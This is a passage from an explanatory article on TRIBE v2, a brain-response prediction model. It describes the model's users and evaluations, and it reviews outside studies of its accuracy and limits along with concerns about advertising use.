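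The medical goal is much further off. Meta describes the volunteers as healthy, and d'Ascoli and colleagues say a future model should cover brain development and disease. A model of the average healthy adult might give doctors a baseline for comparing patients, but v2 has not learned how any disorder changes the brain's responses.

### Who uses it

The most prominent research tool to adopt v2 is BERG, the Brain Encoding Response Generator. Gifford, Roig and Cichy (2025), who helped organise the Algonauts challenge, introduced it so that researchers could test hypotheses on predicted brain responses on a larger scale than scanning allows. BERG offers v2 alongside models of other kinds of brain recording, including recordings from macaques and from electrodes on the surface of the human brain.

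A BERG user supplies one video, audio or text file and gets a prediction for every second, for the whole cortex or chosen regions. For a video, the software extracts the soundtrack and transcribes the speech. It turns a text file into synthetic speech first, so the prediction is for someone listening to the text, not reading it. BERG always uses the unseen-subject layer.

eugenehp's conversion is for programmers who work in Rust. It can process text without Meta's original Python code, but users still need Python to compute the audio and video embeddings.

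Researchers have also used the model in their own studies since its release. Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, used it in place of human participants to repeat an experiment on how people view charts. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) examined whether v2 reproduces the brain's well-known maps of visual position and sound pitch, something Meta's team had not tested. The study of YouTube replays reduced each second of predicted activity to a single number for how strongly a video drives the cortex, and found that this number did not predict which parts people replayed.

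Some of these uses require input quite unlike the training data. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) uses v2 to produce artificial brain recordings for training a model that decodes which picture a person saw. v2 was trained on video, audio and text but not on isolated still pictures, so the researchers turn each picture into a motionless three-second video. They acknowledge that this is far from anything in v2's training data.

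*RABBiT* (2026), which introduces a rival model for speech, uses v2 as a baseline on recordings of people listening to stories. The researchers replace the missing video with zeros, much as modality dropout does. They point out that v2, unlike their specialised model, still had to learn to handle all three modalities together.

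## How well does TRIBE v2 predict people and experiments it has not seen?

TRIBE v2 predicts the average brain response of a new group of people better than a scan of one typical member of the group does. It also reproduces well-known findings about which brain areas respond to faces, places and language. Researchers outside Meta have confirmed some of these strengths and found clear gaps. For example, v2 predicts the response to motion in the right part of the brain, but its predictions don't reproduce the brain's map of where things are in the field of view.

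### New people without further training

d'Ascoli and colleagues tested v2 on the 695 people in the four test datasets. The tests were zero-shot: v2 used its unseen-subject layer, with no further training on the new people.

The team calculated the group correlation by averaging the recordings across people and correlating this average with v2's prediction. To judge whether it was high, they also correlated each person's recording with the average of everyone else. In all four datasets, v2's prediction matched the group average better than most people's recordings did.

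The gap was largest in the Human Connectome Project data, where the group correlation was near 0.4, about twice that of the median person. These recordings are also the least noisy of the four, because they come from a stronger scanner and include the most repetitions of each stimulus.

The tests cover many people but relatively little material. The 176 people in the Human Connectome Project data watched about one hour of film, and the two speech datasets together contain about nine hours of audio. The Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database has 19 hours of film, but its 86 participants each watched one of ten films, so on average fewer than nine people saw each film.

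### Why predicting a group differs from predicting a person

TRIBE v2's group correlation of 0.4 is not comparable with the first TRIBE's winning score of 0.21. The contest compared predictions with recordings of single people, while the group correlation compares them with an average over 176 people. Averaging removes most of the noise, along with most of what is particular to each person.

Suppose that each person's signal is a shared response plus a remainder that is unrelated from one person to the next. Let ρ be the share of the variance in one person's recording that comes from the shared response. In a large group the remainders cancel out, so the group average is close to the shared response itself. One person's recording then correlates with the group average at √ρ. A prediction that correlates with the group average at *q* correlates with one person's recording at

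$$q\sqrt{\rho}$$

If the median person's correlation with the group is 0.2, ρ is 0.04, which gives these rough figures:

| Prediction | Correlation with the group average | Correlation with one person's recording |
|---|---|---|
| TRIBE v2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Another person's recording | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| A perfect prediction of the group average | 1 | 0.2 |

A group correlation of 0.4 therefore corresponds to about 0.08 for a single person. A perfect model of the average viewer would reach only 0.2 for that person, because it leaves out how their responses differ from the average.

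The table also shows why v2 can beat most people's recordings. A recording contains noise and personal quirks, while v2's prediction contains neither. Researchers can get the same benefit by scanning several people and averaging. Under the same assumptions, the average of *k* people's recordings correlates with the group at

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

This comes to 0.38 for four people and 0.42 for five. So on this dataset, v2 was about as good as scanning four or five people. That supports d'Ascoli and colleagues' suggestion that researchers could use v2 to pilot studies with films and stories, although its advantage was smaller on the other three datasets.

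### Adapting v2 with an hour of data

To predict individuals better, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned v2 on half of each new person's recordings, at most an hour, and tested it on the rest. The encoding scores rose significantly in all four datasets and were two to four times as high as those of a linear model trained from scratch on each person.

This comparison is useful for a laboratory choosing between v2 and the usual method. It does not show that v2's transformer is two to four times better than a linear map, because v2 had already learned from 452 hours of other people's recordings and the linear model had not. A fairer test would pretrain a linear model on the same recordings and then fine-tune it on the same hour. The team tested linear models zero-shot and from scratch, but did not report a fine-tuned one. They note that their linear model also benefited from training on several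 people together.

The v2 paper's abstract reports "several-fold improvements in accuracy" over traditional linear models. In the text, gains of that size over a linear model appear only in this comparison.

### How strong was the linear baseline?

d'Ascoli and colleagues also compared v2 with a linear model on people from the training data. It received the same embeddings as v2, and the team trained it in the same way, with up to 30 passes through the data instead of 15 because it learned more slowly. A convolution over nine brain images replaced the transformer. v2 scored significantly higher in every dataset.

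However, the baseline could use only about nine seconds of film, while the transformer could use 100. MedARC's linear model from the contest did best with 45 images, or 67 seconds, and scored 8% higher than with nine.

Part of v2's advantage may therefore come from its longer window, but probably not all of it, since an 8% gain is far too small to explain a two- to four-fold difference. The team also removed slow drift from v2's data, which may make a long window less useful than it was in the contest.

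### Repeating classic experiments with pictures

Many brain experiments use controlled stimuli instead of films. To test whether v2 can predict responses to these stimuli, d'Ascoli and colleagues ran in silico experiments, in which they gave v2 the stimuli and analysed its predicted responses. They compared the results with the Individual Brain Charting dataset, which contains results from standard experiments on real people.

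The first set used pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters. v2 received each one as a motionless video lasting one second, with a new picture every eight seconds. The team took the predicted response five seconds after each picture appeared, when it peaked, and subtracted the average response to the other categories. This gives a contrast map, which shows where the brain responds more to one category than to the rest. (A figure caption in the paper describes a different procedure, in which the team fitted a statistical model to the whole predicted time series.)

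The contrast maps picked out the areas that neuroscientists would expect:

- the fusiform face area for faces
- the parahippocampal place area for places
- the extrastriate body area for bodies
- the visual word-form area for written characters

To measure agreement, the team averaged each map within 360 regions of the cortex and correlated the predicted and measured values across regions. They report a significant correlation. This measure tests whether strong and weak responses are in the right places, but not whether the effects are the right size.

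All of these effects were already well established. A researcher who wants to screen new experiments also needs to know how often v2 predicts an effect that real brains don't show. d'Ascoli and colleagues do not report testing this, for example by repeating experiments that found no difference.

### Repeating language experiments

The team had to change the language experiments more. The sentences were in French, so the team translated them into English, used a text-to-speech program to voice them and used another program to find the timing of each word. In one of the original tasks, people read words flashed on a screen one at a time, but TRIBE v2 received the sentences as speech, with a transcript.

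| Comparison | What v2 predicted |
|---|---|
| Speech and other sounds | More activity for speech in core language areas, mainly the auditory association cortex |
| Emotional and physical pain | More activity for emotional pain in the temporoparietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
| Sentences and word lists | More activity for sentences, mostly on the left, including the temporoparietal junction |
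| Complex and simple sentences | More activity for complex sentences, mostly on the left, including Broca's area |

The predicted maps again resembled the measured ones, and d'Ascoli and colleagues call the agreement striking. Encouragingly, the pattern held despite a change of language and, in one task, from reading to listening. But these changes also make it harder to tell what produced the effects. A speech program may use a different intonation for a list of unrelated words than for a sentence, so v2 could be responding partly to the sound.

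The team tested speech in two ways. The first compared speech with natural sounds. The second was meant to compare parts of a film with and without speech, but the original film was not available, so the team used segments of the Algonauts data instead. This second comparison is weaker evidence that v2 works on new experiments, because v2 had trained on Algonauts data and the people in the original experiment had watched something else. The paper does not specify whether the segments came from the held-out part of the data.

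### Five networks in the output layer

d'Ascoli and colleagues also looked for structure in v2's weights. They applied independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed patterns into distinct sources, to the unseen-subject layer and asked for five components. Each component is a map of the cortex.

They compared these maps with five from NeuroSynth, a tool that combines published brain studies by keyword. The keywords were "primary auditory", "language", "motion", "default network" and "visual". Each component correlated strongly with only one of the five maps.

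This is a good sign that v2's output layer is sensibly organised, but the result is not surprising. Signals from points in the same network tend to rise and fall together in fMRI recordings, and researchers have long found similar networks by applying the same method directly to the recordings. A model that predicts the recordings well should reproduce much of this structure. The team does not report whether extracting more components would give equally recognisable maps.

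### An outside test with charts

Nasirzadeh Orang and While tested v2 in September 2026 on an experiment quite unlike its training data. Walden and colleagues ran the original fMRI study, published in 2018, which compared how people read bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts. Nasirzadeh Orang and While gave v2 the original images, 60 matched pairs in colour and 60 in greyscale, with each image presented as a silent three-second video.

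They subtracted the predicted response to each bubble chart from the response to its matching surface chart and averaged the differences. They then checked, for each region where Walden and colleagues had found a difference, whether v2 predicted the stronger response for the same type of chart. It did in 11 of 14 cases.

| Regions | Colour | Greyscale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital and fusiform (mainly visual) | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 8 |
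| Parietal, frontal and cingulate | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 6 |

If each direction were a coin toss, at least 11 of 14 would match about 3% of the time. The 3% figure overstates the evidence because some regions appear in both experiments, so the 14 results are not independent.

Matching the direction of a difference is also a lenient test. In the frontal regions, the predicted differences were between 0.01 and 0.02 in size, while v2's predictions for an ordinary video mostly ranged from −0.35 to 0.54. Nasirzadeh Orang and While point out that people in the original study had to answer a question about each chart, which v2 could not do. This may explain the weak frontal results, but probably not the error in the left superior parietal lobule. There, v2 predicted a stronger response to surface charts in both experiments, whereas people had responded more to bubble charts in colour.

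They recommend v2 as a supplementary tool for comparing how designs affect perception. They also stress that they were testing v2 against the human results, so the agreement does not independently confirm those results.

### Motion, but no map of the visual field

TRIBE v2 averages V-JEPA 2's embeddings over the whole picture, which suggests an obvious weakness. Jakub Strawa tested for it in November 2026 in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, using the stimuli researchers normally use to map the visual and auditory cortex.

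In people, the left half of the visual field activates the right side of the visual cortex, and the right half activates the left side. Strawa showed v2 flickering checkerboards in one half of the picture at a time and found almost none of this left-right difference in its predictions. Rotating wedges did not reveal a map of position either. Strawa's analysis recovered the map almost perfectly from an artificial model with a known map, so the failure lies in v2's predictions and not in the method.

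With some sizes of ring, v2's predictions seemed to contain a map of distance from the centre of view, which looked like a partial exception. The pattern disappeared with other rings, so Strawa attributes it to overall properties of the images.

v2 also failed to reproduce the map of pitch in the auditory cortex, where neighbouring spots normally prefer neighbouring frequencies. The test tones covered five octaves, but the preferred frequencies of the middle half of the points spanned only 0.14 octaves. This is harder to explain, since TRIBE v2 does not average its audio embeddings over pitch. The training data may be one reason, because they contain mostly speech and film sound. The resolution is also low, with only about 45 points in the primary auditory cortex.

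Motion worked much better. Strawa compared moving dots with still ones and took the 1% of points that responded most to the movement. MT+, an area known to respond to motion, makes up only 0.42% of the cortex but contained 22% of these points. When Strawa removed the videos' silent audio track, the share fell to 11%, still about 25 times what would be expected by chance.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, chose a brain region and repeatedly adjusted a still picture to raise v2's predicted activity there relative to the rest of the cortex. This produced fields of small edges for the early visual areas, larger curves for later areas, streaks for the motion area, and eyes, noses and mouths for the face area.

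The pictures for the place area were less clear, with straight lines but no recognisable scenes, and Bladon and Bent decline to interpret them further. Wishful thinking can also affect how people judge such pictures by eye, and Bladon and Bent replaced one face in their main figure with the clearest one they had produced. Their best face picture raised the predicted activity in the face area to 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a real face. The method therefore finds pictures for which v2 predicts unusually strong activity, but a real brain might not respond to them in the same way.

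The two studies' findings are consistent. TRIBE v2 distinguishes edges, faces and movement, but it makes nearly the same prediction wherever they appear on the screen. Researchers can reasonably use it to compare responses to different kinds of content, but not for experiments that depend on position.

### Replays and memorable videos

In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Barada Sahu and Shivesh Pandey tested whether v2's output predicts viewers' behaviour. They compared it with YouTube's "most replayed" graphs for the first minute of 48 videos, after removing the effect of position in the video, since people often replay openings. The correlation was 0.058, which was not significantly different from zero or from the 0.040 they got with loudness alone.

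A more flexible model that learned from v2's full predictions initially reached 0.47, but so did a control that ignored the predicted brain activity and used only the average replay curve of the other videos. With a stricter correction for position, the model's predictions fitted a video's own replay curve no better than they fitted the curves of unrelated videos.

Brain activity may still be useful for predicting replays. Sahu and Pandey note that the released model predicts an average person's responses and leaves out the deeper brain areas involved in reward. They also had only enough videos to rule out correlations above about 0.14.

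Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, asked whether v2 can help predict which short videos people will remember. v2 computes its predictions from the video, so they might add nothing to the video embeddings it starts with. Rodrigues therefore fitted one model to v2's predicted brain responses and another to embeddings from V-JEPA 2. The scores are rank correlations with how well people remembered the videos:

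| Videos | Predicted brain responses | V-JEPA 2 embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Memento10k, 499 clips | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem, 820 clips | 0.415 | 0.368 |

Each method did better than the other on one dataset, and this pattern held however Rodrigues divided the clips for testing. Rodrigues acknowledges that the brain responses did worse on Memento10k, contrary to the prediction in the original plan. This result is notable because v2's training data include brain recordings of people watching clips from the same collection.

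The win on VideoMem is also in doubt because the control may have come from a smaller V-JEPA 2 network than the one inside v2, which would give v2's predictions an advantage. Rodrigues describes embeddings of 1,024 numbers, but the version inside v2 produces 1,408.

### Artificial recordings for training decoders

v2's artificial recordings proved more useful for training image decoders, as Yohann Benchetrit and colleagues found in *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*. All six authors work at Meta and four of them also worked on v2, so it is not an independent test, but the decoders had to work on real recordings.

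The team trained each decoder on a mixture of real recordings and v2's predictions for other pictures, then tested how often it ranked the correct picture among its top ten. Adding the predictions improved this top-ten accuracy by up to 68% when real data were scarce. In one dataset, a simple linear decoder trained with the predictions needed about 4 hours of real recordings to match its accuracy with 13.3 hours of real recordings alone. In the other, it needed 7 hours instead of 10.

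When the researchers shuffled the artificial responses so that they no longer matched the pictures, the decoders did worse, so v2's predictions must contain real information about the pictures. But adding more artificial data eventually stopped helping and sometimes lowered accuracy. The best amount depended on the dataset and the decoder, and Benchetrit and colleagues conclude that users have to find the right mixture for each case. Without any real recordings, the linear decoder performed at chance in one dataset and only slightly above it in the other.

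### Limits that Meta's team acknowledges

D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI is slow, that v2 omits some senses and treats people as passive viewers, and that it can be hard to tell why a deep network makes its predictions. But they cite the five networks in v2's output layer as evidence that researchers can interpret the model.

*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a paper on models built from the biology of neurons, notes that TRIBE v2 does not show how receptors, or the balance between excitation and inhibition, produce the activity it predicts. The paper therefore treats v2 as a complement to biological models, not a replacement.

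### Concerns about commercial use

A model that predicts brain responses without a scanner could also help companies design content to hold people's attention. Sahu and Pandey warn that a reliable predictor of engagement could be used for "attention-optimized and manipulative media", though their result suggests that v2 does not predict engagement reliably.

In *From Seeing to Remembering*, Dang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built that uses v2 to make AI-generated videos more memorable, and they name advertising as one application. The system generates a video and uses v2's predictions to estimate how memorable it is. A language model then rewrites the prompt for the next round. After 20 rounds, the system picks the best video.

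In a test with 30 people, viewers recognised 85% of these videos when they saw them again, significantly more than the 77% for videos from Seedance 2.5, a leading commercial video generator. But this does not show that the predicted brain responses caused the improvement. The two sets of videos came from different generators, and Dang and colleagues did not test a version that replaced v2 with an ordinary memorability predictor. Rodrigues's results suggest that video embeddings might work about as well as v2.

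v2's licence forbids commercial use, which limits what other companies can do with the released model. It gives less protection against the spread of what people learn from it. Dang and colleagues found that close-ups and sudden movement tended to raise predicted memorability, and their improved prompts also raised it with a different video generator. An advertiser could copy such techniques without ever running v2.

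The licence also doesn't restrict Meta, which owns v2 and earns most of its revenue from advertising. The v2 paper presents the model as a tool for neuroscience and does not discuss advertising or manipulation.
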